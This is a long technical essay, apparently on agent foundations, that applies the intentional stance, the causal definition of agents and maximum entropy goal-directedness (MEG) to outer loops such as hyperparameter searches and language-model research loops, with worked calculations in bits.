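| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Ahead until it meets a wall, then a turn | 29 | 66 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93 | 133 with a fixed goal, 44 if the goal can change |
| At random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

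Most of these verdicts match intuition, including the one on the inefficient route to the blue balloon. The verdict on the change of direction depends on which agents the observer considers. If they all have fixed goals, the triangle looks like a device, but if the observer allows for a rare change of goal, the same path is strong evidence of an agent. The formula also allows for only two possibilities, a device or an agent. It therefore put the probability of a device at 92 per cent for the random walk, even though both descriptions did worse than guessing among the four moves, which takes two bits a step, or 200 bits in total.

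### Counting bits in the running example

The same arithmetic works for the loop that picks one of eight settings. Take ten of its problems, with nine hits and one miss. An observer who assumes random choice gives each candidate a probability of 1/8, which costs 3 bits a problem and 30 bits in all. The agent hypothesis is that the loop aims at the best candidate and picks it with probability 0.9, with the other seven equally likely. A hit then costs 0.152 bits. A miss has a probability of 1/70 and costs 6.129 bits. The total is

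9 × 0.152 + 6.129 ≈ 7.5 bits

This is 22.5 bits better than random choice, or odds of about six million to one. The calculation assumes that the observer knew the error rate beforehand. The formula of Orseau and colleagues instead averages over all error rates. It gives the record a probability of 1/770, or 9.6 bits, which is still more than 20 bits better than random choice.

Given the early scores, the loop's exact code predicts all ten choices with certainty, including the miss, so it predicts better than the agent hypothesis by 7.5 bits, or 0.75 bits per problem. But the code takes longer to state than the goal, and under Solomonoff's prior each extra bit of description counts as one bit against a hypothesis. Suppose the code's description is 750 bits longer, which is about 94 characters of text. After ten problems, the agent hypothesis is still 742.5 bits ahead overall. Its lead shrinks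 by 0.75 bits per problem, so the code overtakes it after about 1,000 problems.

The better description changes from agent to device between the tenth problem and the two-thousandth, although the loop works in the same way on both. Which description is better also depends on what the observer already has. An engineer with the source file open doesn't have to count the code's length, so for her the code is the better description from the start. Someone who sees only finished results can't use the code, because its predictions require the early scores. To use the agent hypothesis, an observer has to train all eight candidates to the end to know which was best. Dennett could accept all this, because he thought that whether a system counts as an intentional system depends partly on the observer, but that how well the stance works for a given observer is an objective matter.

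The goal-based prediction keeps its 22.5-bit advantage over chance even when an observer can predict the loop better from its code. The loop picks the best candidate far more often than chance regardless of who observes it, and a later criterion, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), builds on a margin of this kind.

The agent hypothesis can also be made to predict as well as the code does. Agents may have false beliefs, so we can suppose the loop believes that a candidate in the lower half after a tenth of the training time never wins. The hypothesis then predicts the misses too, and the belief takes about as long to state as the early-stopping rule, so neither description has much advantage. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the thermostat, for which "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the set point" are about equally simple.

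The simple agent hypothesis and the code differ in how well they predict the loop after something changes. If an engineer rewrites the early-stopping rule, the old code no longer helps predict what the loop will do, but the loop will probably still return the best candidate most of the time. If someone instead gives the unchanged loop problems where the best candidate nearly always starts slowly, the agent hypothesis will still predict success nine times in ten, while the code correctly predicts failure. A good record on past problems does not show which of these changes would make the goal description unreliable, so one also has to know something about the mechanism.

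### Do stated hypotheses predict the next experiment?

In a language-model research loop, the model writes down why it is trying each change, and an observer can use these reasons to ascribe beliefs to it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that the probabilities language models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially in highly capable models, but it tested this on decision problems, which are a small part of what such models do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also ascribes a belief to the extent that it helps to predict behaviour, but warns that a change of context easily changes what a language model believes, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. Much of the context in a research loop is the log, so it makes more sense to ascribe beliefs to the model together with its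 log than to the model alone.

A hypothesis written just before an experiment trivially predicts that experiment, because the code edit implements the hypothesis. A fairer test is whether what the model writes at one turn is a better predictor of what it does at the next turn than a simple rule such as "another small change to the best version so far".

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one such loop for about ten weeks. A language model had to design an unusual type of image classifier, testing one change at a time and recording the motivation and result of each. People wrote the brief, revised it between phases and repaired breakdowns, but the model chose every experiment. It ran about 150 jobs and used about 2,400 hours of processor time. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rose by 26.92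 percentage points, 21.41 of them from the first hypothesis. The model kept between 32 and 38 per cent of its changes in the earlier phases and 12 per cent in the last, which used the much larger ImageNet collection.

The simple rule predicted well in that last phase. After the model found its best design, its next five hypotheses were all narrow variations on it, and all five failed. During this stretch, the model repeatedly wrote that it should change course, once that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", and then proposed another variation on the next turn. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent to the announced pivot and 10 per cent to another variation would have had a log loss of 3.3 bits each time this happened, compared with 0.15 bits if the percentages were reversed. The sixth hypothesis was a real departure, and it also failed.

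Safdar and Saadeldin found the same tendency throughout the second and third phases, where every hypothesis extended the current best design. Other regularities in the log are nearly as simple. After a success, the model almost always ran a check to isolate the new component's contribution. After a bold failure, it made cautious proposals for several turns. The brief listed directions, such as distillation from a larger model, that the model read but never tried on its own initiative. A researcher who wanted the best design might well have tried some of them.

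The rule "keep the change only if it beats the best score" also fits the model's decisions on 109 of the 111 hypotheses in the published record. In one exception, the model discarded a change that gained 0.01 points. In the other, it rejected a design that scored 84.11 per cent on CIFAR-100, a harder set of images, although the design that won that phase scored 83.37 per cent. The model might have rejected it because it broke a size limit or was trained for a different length of time, but the record gives no reason. The 109 matches are weak evidence of a goal, because the instructions contained the rule and the model was following them.

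The stated hypotheses look better in an experiment from *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's main system, a language model proposes a pool of candidates and a model-based search picks which ones to test. Someone with the code can therefore predict which candidates will be picked from a given pool, but not what the pool will contain. For comparison, Yu, Song and colleagues also ran the language model without the statistical model or the formula, so it chose every experiment from its own notes. In this setup, it edited the training code of a small language model. Each run lasted five minutes and was scored in bits per byte, as in Parameter Golf, so lower is better. Over the loop's 875 experiments, the language model running it occasionally reviewed the whole log and wrote down lessons from it.

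Yu and colleagues divide the run into five phases:

| Working hypothesis | What the loop then tried | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| The network is too small | Deeper and wider networks | 1.0101 |
| Size no longer helps, but a cheap memory for short word patterns might | Several kinds of lookup memory | 0.9907 |
| The memory works best with a smaller core network | Narrower networks, then new learning rates | 0.9587 |
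| The new design works only in a narrow range | Repeats, and widths on either side | 0.9578 |
| Spare memory on the processor should go to larger batches | A grid of batch sizes and schedules | 0.9559 |

The move to a narrower network is hard to predict with the simple rule of "another small change", because widening had helped in the first phase. The hypothesis about a smaller core explains the reversal, and it led to the largest gain after the first phase. In the last 500 or so experiments, however, the model mostly searched close to its best design, as the simple rule would have predicted, and the score barely changed. The full system reached 0.9342, and Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing statistical model, without which the language model could not reliably estimate where improvement was likely.

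The two logs suggest that stated hypotheses help prediction most when a loop changes direction, and that a simple rule does at least as well the rest of the time. The evidence is thin because each study followed a single run, and Yu and colleagues drew up their table of phases afterwards, when it was easy to match hypotheses to the experiments that followed. Neither study scored forecasts. A future study could do this by giving forecasters the log up to a given turn, showing the model's plans to only half of them, and measuring how many bits the plans save in predicting the next experiment.

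Even a loop that the intentional stance predicts well may not have the goal stated in its brief. Someone who wanted the best possible design would sometimes go back to an earlier version, or combine two ideas that had failed separately. The model that Safdar and Saadeldin studied behaved more as if it wanted the next experiment to beat the current best. They attribute most of this to the keep-or-discard rule, and the rest to the model's caution and its preference for familiar papers. Partway through the study, people gave the model access to the literature, allowed it to change code and told it to ground its ideas in published work. The share of hypotheses that altered code then rose from 5 to 76 per cent, although nobody had changed the model's abilities, which fits the explanation that the workflow shaped its behaviour. Because people made the three changes together, the study can't separate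 their effects. But if the workflow matters this much, the goal that best predicts a loop may change when someone edits its instructions.

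## The causal-model definition: would the loop choose differently if its choices had different effects?

We can often predict a system's behaviour well by assuming it has a goal, even if the system wouldn't change its behaviour when that behaviour stopped serving the goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a plumber's plug would. If the pipe were wider, the plumber would fetch a bigger plug, but the rock would be the same size and would let water through.

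Kenton and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (the rule by which it chooses what to do) if its actions had different effects. They object that the method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, and so may classify the rock as an agent. The method also has trouble with very simple systems, because a single choice between two options already has such a short description that no goal could shorten it. But a simple system can still adapt, and one can test whether it does by changing the effects of its actions.

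### Variables and their mechanisms

The definition relies on structural causal models, which consist of a set of variables with an equation for each. The equation for a variable B has the form

B = f(parents of B, ε)

where the parents are the variables that directly affect B, and ε is random noise. In the graph of the model, an arrow runs from A to B if the equation for B depends on A. An intervention replaces one of the equations. For example, do(B = b) fixes B at the value b whatever its parents are. A soft intervention swaps f for another function, so B can still vary.

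The main example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, which is the variable D. Because the floor is icy, it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is D → X → U. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

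pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it goes left, the probability is 0.30, so it should go right.

A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have the same graph and the same success rate. To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary, or object-level, variable a mechanism variable. The mechanism of B, written B̃, determines how B depends on its parents. Here X̃ is the slipperiness of the floor, Ũ is how often the cheese is on each side, and D̃ is the mouse's policy.

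Mechanisms can affect one another. If someone changes q to 0.1, a mouse that goes right will succeed only 30 per cent of the time. A real mouse that learns this will start going left, so the graph has an arrow Ũ → D̃. The real mouse will also change direction if the floor becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side, which gives an arrow X̃ → D̃. The graph for the clockwork mouse has neither arrow.

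These changes to q and p are mechanism interventions, lasting changes to how one variable depends on others that give the system a chance to adapt. The experimenter moves the cheese for all future trials, lets the mouse learn from repeated attempts, and then examines its policy. Moving the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning is an object-level intervention. The mouse can't adapt to that, however capable it is, because it has no way to find out in time.

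### How the algorithms find decisions and goals

The paper gives an algorithm that finds the arrows by exhaustive testing. For each pair of variables A and B, it holds all the others fixed, varies A, and draws an arrow from A to B if the distribution of B changes even once.

An arrow between two mechanisms doesn't yet show that there is a decision. The mouse responds to the slipperiness of the floor only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese, and a mechanism might also respond to another for no purpose at all. The algorithm therefore makes two more checks on each arrow Ã → B̃ and labels the arrow terminal if it passes both:

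- B̃ must still respond to Ã after the experimenter has cut A off from everything that A affects. This shows that A matters for its own sake and not merely as a means.
- B̃ must stop responding to Ã after the experimenter has cut B off from everything that B affects. This shows that the response has to do with B's consequences.

The arrow X̃ → D̃ is not terminal, because the mouse would have no reason to respond to the ice if getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up. The arrow Ũ → D̃ is terminal, because U affects nothing else in the model and there is nothing to cut. If the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse would have no reason to respond to where the cheese was.

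Another algorithm then uses the labels to identify decisions, utilities and agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves its mechanism. A utility is something that the decision serves to bring about. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent, and a model without terminal arrows contains no agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms recover the true agents, decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

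1. If one links each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it directly affects, every connected cluster contains all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each. This rules out two agents that share a utility.
2. After any set of mechanism interventions, every agent chooses as well as possible in every situation, given what the others do.
3. If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
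4. Terminal arrows run only into the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

The loop in the running example misses the best candidate one time in ten. This violates the assumption of optimal choice, so the theorem does not apply to the loop. The algorithms can still detect a decision under weaker conditions. The model must include the utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the system's behaviour. Some available intervention must also change which policy is best, and the system must be able to respond. If these conditions hold, the algorithms will find the decision, though they may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

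### The thermostat and its makers

The thermostat passes the feedback test but is not an agent by the causal definition. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. The thermostat's designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

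Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If actions had different effects, training would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. After training, the policy is frozen and in general won't adapt to such changes, so the policy alone is usually not an agent. They consider it an important insight that much of simple agents' goal-directedness comes from the process that creates them.

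By this reasoning, even the list of experiments in a fixed search belongs to an agent if we count the person who wrote it, because she would have listed other learning rates if she had known they would work better. But then almost anything that someone designed for a purpose also passes, including the rock if a plumber cut it to fit.

Ryan Carey pressed this point in a comment on the post that introduced the paper, *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022), on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. Everitt also hoped to define "proper agents", which can adapt without repeating the process that made them, but he called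 his thoughts on this half-developed. Outer loops are better candidates for proper agency than thermostats because they can adapt while they run.

### The test on an outer loop

Four variables are enough to apply the test to an outer loop. D is the setting, M is the trained model, V is its validation score, and W is the real-world outcome, such as how often the model gives its users a correct answer. The setting affects the model, and the model affects both the score and the outcome, so the arrows are D → M, M → V and M → W. The mechanism D̃ is how the loop arrives at a setting. M̃ is the training data and code, Ṽ is the evaluation program with its held-out data, and W̃ is how people use the model.

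Suppose a fixed search trains models at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and 0.01 scores highest. Someone then permanently changes the training data, and 0.001 now scores highest. The search still tries the same four rates in the same order. If D is the next rate to try, D̃ responds to nothing, so the causal model contains no decision. But if D is the rate the search keeps at the end, D changes from 0.01 to 0.001.

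The kept rate is a decision if there is a terminal arrow from Ṽ to D̃. If someone changes the evaluation so that it ranks a different model first, the program keeps a different rate, so there is an arrow. It is terminal because V affects nothing else in this causal model, which leaves no further effects to cut off. If the learning rate had no effect on the trained model, all four scores would tie, apart from noise, and the program would return the first rate on its list whatever the evaluation measured. The kept rate is therefore a decision, and the validation score is its utility.

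A fixed search therefore fails the feedback test but can pass the causal one. Its four training runs correspond to the mouse's practice trials, because they show what each rate does before the program commits to one. The program adapts only minimally, through a single comparison at the end. Someone who finds the verdict too generous can argue that D should be the next experiment, since the definition doesn't determine which variable to use.

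In the other three kinds of loop, earlier scores also shape the next experiment, so a lasting change to the data or the evaluation program alters what the loop tries next.

Such a response isn't enough to make the choice a decision. The program that seeds a random-number generator with the last digit of each score also responds, but it would respond the same way if the setting had no effect on the model. The arrow from Ṽ to D̃ is therefore not terminal, so the program's choice is not a decision.

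A model-based search can look like this program early in its run. Suppose the learning rate makes no difference to the score, but the search's statistical model predicts a score of 60 for rates far from any it has tried. The formula will tend to pick rates near those already tried if every run scores 80, and rates far from them if every run scores 40. The choice responds to the score without affecting it, so a strict application of the algorithm would rule it out as a decision. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring a policy after learning has converged, when the search would have tried all the rates and found them equal. Strictly, convergence would take infinitely many trials, and an outer loop usually stops when its budget runs out.

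Interventions can settle whether the loop in the running example seeks the best of all eight candidates or the best of the four that survive early stopping, a question the feedback test left open. The candidate that ranks sixth after a tenth of the training time would finish at 88. Suppose someone changes the later part of training so that this candidate would finish at 95, with the same early score. The loop still drops it and returns the candidate that finishes at 86. If the change instead raises one of the other three survivors to 95, the loop returns that one. Its choice responds to the final scores of the survivors but not to those of the candidates it drops, so "the best of the four" is the better description of its goal.

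### When the outcome changes but the score does not

Suppose the loop tunes an image classifier, and the held-out photographs were all taken in daylight. Users then start taking most of their pictures at night. This changes W̃, and a different setting now gives users the most correct answers. But the evaluation program still uses the daylight photographs, so the scores and the loop's choices stay the same. W̃ therefore has no effect on D̃. By the causal definition, the loop's goal is the validation score and not the outcome, even if its designers chose the score to stand in for the outcome.

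However, if users complain, the designers can add night photographs to the held-out data, and the loop will then keep a different setting. In that case, the composite system has adapted to the outcome through the path W̃ → Ṽ → D̃. If the designers never hear of the problem or don't act on it, the composite system hasn't adapted either.

With all four variables in the model, the algorithms find only one utility, the validation score. They hold the evaluation program fixed while checking whether D̃ responds to W̃, so the designers can't rewrite it. The arrow from W̃ to Ṽ isn't terminal, because V affects nothing in the model, so cutting off V's effects can't make Ṽ's response disappear. But if the modeller includes only D, M and W, nothing holds the evaluation program fixed. D̃ then responds directly to W̃, and the algorithms label the outcome as the utility. The people and the software are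 the same in both cases, but the first model represents the system as seeking a score and the second as seeking the real-world outcome.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar indirect path in systems that recommend online content. Earlier work had suggested that such a system should maximise not actual clicks but those predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no reason to manipulate the user's opinions. But engineers usually fit the user model to past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. An outer loop could have a path like this even if no designer was watching. For example, if software regularly refilled the held-out data with recent pictures from users, a shift to night photography would affect the score.

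Whether a system adapts also depends on how long the experimenter waits. A model-based search might respond to new data within a few runs, while its designers might take months to respond to a change in how people use the product. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues compare a person who feels cold and puts on a coat with a species that grows warmer fur over evolutionary time. They suggest adding interventions at different timescales to the framework to measure how fast a system adapts.

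### Can a language model with frozen weights adapt?

In most language-model research loops, the weights (parameters) of the model that proposes the experiments stay fixed throughout the run. In this respect the model resembles the frozen policy, which is usually not an agent, but its proposals depend on the log, which grows during the run. *Agency from a causal perspective* uses Dennett's classification of agents into those that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. It suggests that language models probably belong in the last group, because people can teach them some things in the prompt.

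The answer depends partly on what we call the policy. If the policy is the whole function from possible logs to proposals, the language model's weights determine it, and changing the training data or the evaluation program will not alter it. If the policy is what the language model tends to propose at a given stage of the run, those changes can alter it by changing the log.

An example in *Discovering Agents* favours the second reading. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward that depends on its pick. Its code never changes, but its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. When Kenton and colleagues merge the rounds into one choice and one reward, their method identifies the choice as a decision and the reward as its utility. Ånestrand (2024) develops this into a general method in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal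 Perspective*. He first models a learning process step by step, without agents, and then derives a model of the system after learning has converged, which may contain agents with goals. Similarly, the fixed formula of a model-based search or a language model with frozen weights and a growing log can be part of an adaptive system.

Finding out whether a particular language model adapts requires an experiment. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) provides a useful design, although it studied agents that look up evidence to answer questions. It kept the loop the same and gave the agent faithful evidence, misleading evidence or none. A similar test of a research loop could give the same language model the same brief and starting script in three sets of runs. In the first set, the log reports the real scores. In the second, the evaluation program consistently gives higher scores to something that normally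 hurts performance, such as very small networks. In the third, the log lists the experiments without scores. If the proposals move towards small networks only in the second set, the language model has adapted to the effects of its choices.

The favoured change has to go against common practice, because otherwise the model might propose it from prior knowledge alone. All the runs must use the same script at each stage, since a keep-or-discard rule would carry information about the scores into the next trial. Some runs should also have scores that vary independently of the edits, to check that the response disappears when the choices have no effect.

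The published experiments mostly withhold feedback or give it less often, and their results are mixed. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) had language models choose which genes to test in laboratory screens for genes that influence a given trait. Every model did worse when the researchers hid which of its earlier picks had succeeded. The paper also cites an earlier study in which several such systems largely did not respond to feedback, and another in which sufficiently capable models benefited substantially from it.

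*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) found no detectable benefit from repeated feedback. In one version, a language model received reports on the results and could repeatedly adjust a statistical model and the rule for choosing the next measurements. In the other, it could adjust them only once, at the start. The repeated version ranked candidates slightly worse, by 0.011 on a transformed correlation scale (interval from 0.028 worse to 0.007 better). The paper notes that this doesn't prove the two versions equivalent.

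The control run by Ning and colleagues also suggests that the log helps. But withholding the whole log removes both the scores and the list of ideas already tried, so the model may simply have repeated earlier ideas. None of these results shows what a language model would do if its choices had different effects, which is what the causal definition depends on.

A quicker test would be to tell the model about the change, which an experimenter could do by writing in the brief that the evaluation now favours small networks. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) words the definition in terms of what systems would do "if they were aware" that their decisions had different effects. But a language model that then proposed small networks might only be treating the sentence in the brief as an instruction, so the evidence would be stronger if the model worked out the change from its scores. The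 paper also requires an agent to be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. A model-based search does this explicitly, but population-based training has no obvious representation of that kind.

### One agent or two

Actor-critic, a well-known reinforcement learning method, shows that even the number of agents can depend on the level of detail. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor uses these predictions to choose an action. The action leads to a new state of the environment, which determines the actual reward. Kenton and colleagues give the actor a utility equal to the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)², so if it predicts a reward of 5 and the actual reward is 3, its utility is −4.

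When the actions start to lead to different states, the critic's best ratings change, and so does its policy. The actor's policy doesn't change if the experimenter holds the critic's policy fixed, because the actor follows the ratings, which stay the same. The algorithms find two agents, an actor that seeks high ratings and a critic that seeks accurate ones, and neither seeks reward. But if the model includes only the action, the state and the reward, the algorithms find a single agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate.

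It would be a mistake to keep the critic's ratings in the model but treat the actor as mere machinery, because this mixes the two levels. The model would then imply that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although in practice it is trying to influence both. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) work out when a single-agent model can legitimately replace a model with several agents. They regard a group as a collective agent if its joint actions can be viewed as rational and goal-directed. In their actor-critic example, the single reward-seeking agent is a valid simplification of the two-agent model.

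A model-based search has a similar structure. The statistical model predicts scores, and the formula picks a setting based on those predictions. If someone changes the training data but holds the predictions fixed, the formula picks the same setting. A detailed causal model would therefore have one part that seeks accurate predictions and another that seeks a high value of the formula. A causal model that leaves out the predictions would treat the whole search as one agent that seeks a high validation score. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is more useful for predicting how the search will affect the score.

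The algorithms can also merge agents that are really separate. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that assists a person and shares that person's utility, a case their first assumption rules out. The algorithms attribute all the decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues count as an error. The algorithms might well give the same result for Athanor, since four copies of Claude work towards a common goal measured by the same benchmarks. That would less clearly be an error, because the copies have the same weights and build on one another's results.

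### Which variables, and which of them are mechanisms?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a variable counts as a decision or a utility only relative to the other variables in the model. They illustrate this with three variables, which are the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. Without correctness, the blueprint is still a decision, but its utility is the thermometer.

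None of these descriptions is unreasonable, since someone did design the thermometer to give correct readings. In the comments on the post, zac_kenton expected merging variables to change how many agents there are and which variables count as decisions, but not whether there is an agent. He had no results to support this, and the paper's claims are more cautious. If a model of a fixed search leaves out the final pick and everything that depends on it, the model contains no agent.

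A more serious objection is that the paper that proposes the definition never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it. The algorithms find no agent if the cheese's position and the mouse's response are drawn as ordinary variables, but they find one if the same two variables are labelled as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues argue that these are essentially the same causal model, so the verdict shouldn't differ.

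Carey made the related objection that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing which part of it is the policy, and he doubted that there was an objectively right answer. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it. Everitt agreed that the method relies on a division of the variables, but replied that in a repeated game, such as the bandit's, the division follows naturally once one has chosen the ordinary variables.

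This reply works well for a search over learning rates. The rate, the model and the score change from one run to the next, but the training code and evaluation program stay the same, so they are the mechanisms. The reply works less well for a language-model research loop, which rewrites its training code. The loop chooses that code, so the code belongs to D, while the parts that the loop cannot edit belong to M̃. If an engineer also let the loop edit the data preparation, that part would move from M̃ to D. Two modellers could still agree if both listed what the loop can change before applying the test.

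### The cost of the experiments and the yes-or-no answer

If a loop has a short, readable search rule, its code often shows which changes will affect its choices. If the loop contains a language model, someone has to run experiments to find out. zac_kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, since the algorithm checks every pair, but each check may involve many combinations of the other variables.

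Suppose we only want to know which mechanisms affect the setting in the model with D, M, V and W. Preparing two versions each of M̃, Ṽ and W̃ gives eight combinations. Language models vary from run to run, so we might repeat each combination ten times, for a total of 80 campaigns. At $12,000 each, which is what Athanor's campaign cost, they would cost $960,000, not counting any checks for terminal arrows. A small loop that tunes a small model would be much cheaper to test. A composite system would be harder to test, because nobody can reset the designers to what they knew before the experiment.

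Everitt wrote that the existence of practical algorithms was almost irrelevant, because he saw the main value of the work in clarifying concepts. The definition does help clarify outer loops, since the questions about D, V and W have clear answers for a simple search even if nobody runs the full algorithm.

Even a complete set of experiments gives only a yes-or-no answer. One response is enough for an arrow, so a loop that adapts to one change in a hundred can get the same answer as a loop that adapts to all of them. If the early-stopping rule in the running example dropped six of the eight candidates instead of four, the loop would miss more of the best ones, but it would still count as an agent because its choice would still respond to the final scores of the other two. *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests measuring how effectively a system adapts by comparing its performance with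 and without an intervention.

MacDermott and colleagues instead propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures goal-directedness as a number and needs no mechanism variables. They concede that MEG covers only observed conditions, and that distinguishing a real goal from one that happens to fit the observed behavior may require interventions like those in *Discovering Agents*.

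## Measures of goal-directedness: how strongly does the loop pursue its score?

MEG quantifies the intentional stance. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. A loop that finds the best setting nine times in ten gets a higher value than one that finds it half the time, although both may pass the causal test.

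### From a goal to a number

The observer first specifies a decision with a finite set of options, what the system can see when it decides, and a utility function U that represents the supposed goal. In one example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The goal alone doesn't predict the mouse's choices, because a mouse can be good or bad at pursuing it. The method therefore covers every level of success. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, it uses the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random way of achieving exactly that much. Any other policy would include habits that the goal doesn't explain. For a single decision, these maximum entropy policies all have the form

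P(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′, s])

where s is what the system sees, d is an option, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β expresses how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain.

The observer then finds the β that best predicts the actual choices, and compares those predictions with uniform guessing among the N options:

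MEG = max over β of the average of [log P(d | s) − log(1/N)]

If the system makes several decisions, their terms are added together. For the mouse, the best β is ln 2, which gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is then −0.50 in natural logarithms, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, so MEG is 0.19, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 1 bit.

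MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility by a constant, or adding one, doesn't change MEG. An engineer can therefore record a validation score as 0.88 or 88 and get the same result, because β adjusts to the scale. If β were fixed at 1, the always-successful mouse would score as more goal-directed when the cheese was worth 2 instead of 1. But the multiplier can also be negative, so a system that always gets the lowest possible score can have the same MEG as one that always gets the highest. They suggest giving MEG a minus sign for any policy that does worse than chance, but don't do so in the paper.

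MEG ranges from zero to log N per decision. A system reaches the maximum if there is always a single best option and the system always takes it. MEG is zero if the decision can't affect the utility. For instance, if the training script ignored the learning rate, no way of choosing the rate could count as pursuing a high score.

### The running example in bits

Let U be 1 if the loop returns the best of the eight candidates and 0 otherwise. The most random policy with a success rate of 0.9 picks the best candidate with probability 0.9 and each of the other seven with probability 0.1/7. This is also the policy that best predicts the loop, so

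MEG = 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/7) + 3 ≈ 2.25 bits per problem

out of a possible 3. It is the same advantage over chance as the 22.5 bits for ten problems in the earlier calculation.

| How the loop chooses | MEG, in bits per problem |
|---|---|
| At random | 0 |
| As in the running example | 2.25 |
| Trains all eight to the end and returns the highest scorer | 3 |
| Trains all eight to the end and returns the lowest scorer | 0.19 |

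Always returning the lowest scorer gets only 0.19 bits, because this utility depends only on whether the loop picks the best candidate, and random choice misses the best one seven times in eight. If U were the final score, the same rule would get 3 bits, provided that a single candidate always had the lowest score.

The rule in the third row takes one line of code and gets 3 bits. A researcher who studied each dataset for a week, reasoned about all eight settings and always chose correctly would get the same score. MEG depends only on how the choices relate to the goal, so it can't distinguish a trivial selection rule from deliberation.

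The maximum also rises with the number of options and decisions. With 1,024 candidates, the one-line rule would get 10 bits per problem. Ning and colleagues' software made a keep-or-discard decision after each of 1,197 trials, and those decisions could be worth up to 1,197 bits without any contribution from the language model. MacDermott and colleagues accept this growth because they interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a longer record can contain more evidence. Dividing by the maximum allows comparison between loops of different sizes and gives 75 per cent for the running example.

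The result also depends on the utility U. If U is 1 for the best of the four candidates that survive early stopping, the loop always succeeds and its MEG is 3 bits, so this goal fits better than "the best of all eight". The interventions on the later part of training favoured the same description. U could also be the final score itself. If, on every problem, one candidate would finish at 88, one at 86 and six at 60, and the loop's misses are all 86s, MEG is 2.53 bits. If the misses were all 60s, MEG would be only 1.53 bits, even with the same number of misses, because a system that pursues high scores but sometimes errs should make small errors more often than large ones.

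The four kinds of outer loop differ in which of their decisions can have positive MEG. In a fixed search that draws four learning rates at random, MEG is zero for the proposals and up to 2 bits for the choice of the best one. If an experienced engineer wrote the list, MEG could be higher for the proposals, because good choices raise it even if no result influenced them. In population-based training, MEG can be high for the choice of which models to copy, but it is zero for multiplying a learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2 at random. In model-based search, MEG should be positive for the proposals if the search's predictions are any good. For a language-model research loop, one would have to measure MEG to find out.

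### What happened in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a grid of 4 by 10 squares called CliffWorld. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but there is a cliff along the top row between them, and wind sometimes pushes the agent a square further up than it intended. It receives +10 on a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They calculated MEG for this reward and also trained a neural network to find whichever reward best explained the agent's behaviour. The results are in natural-log units, each worth about 1.44 bits:

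| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the reward the network found |
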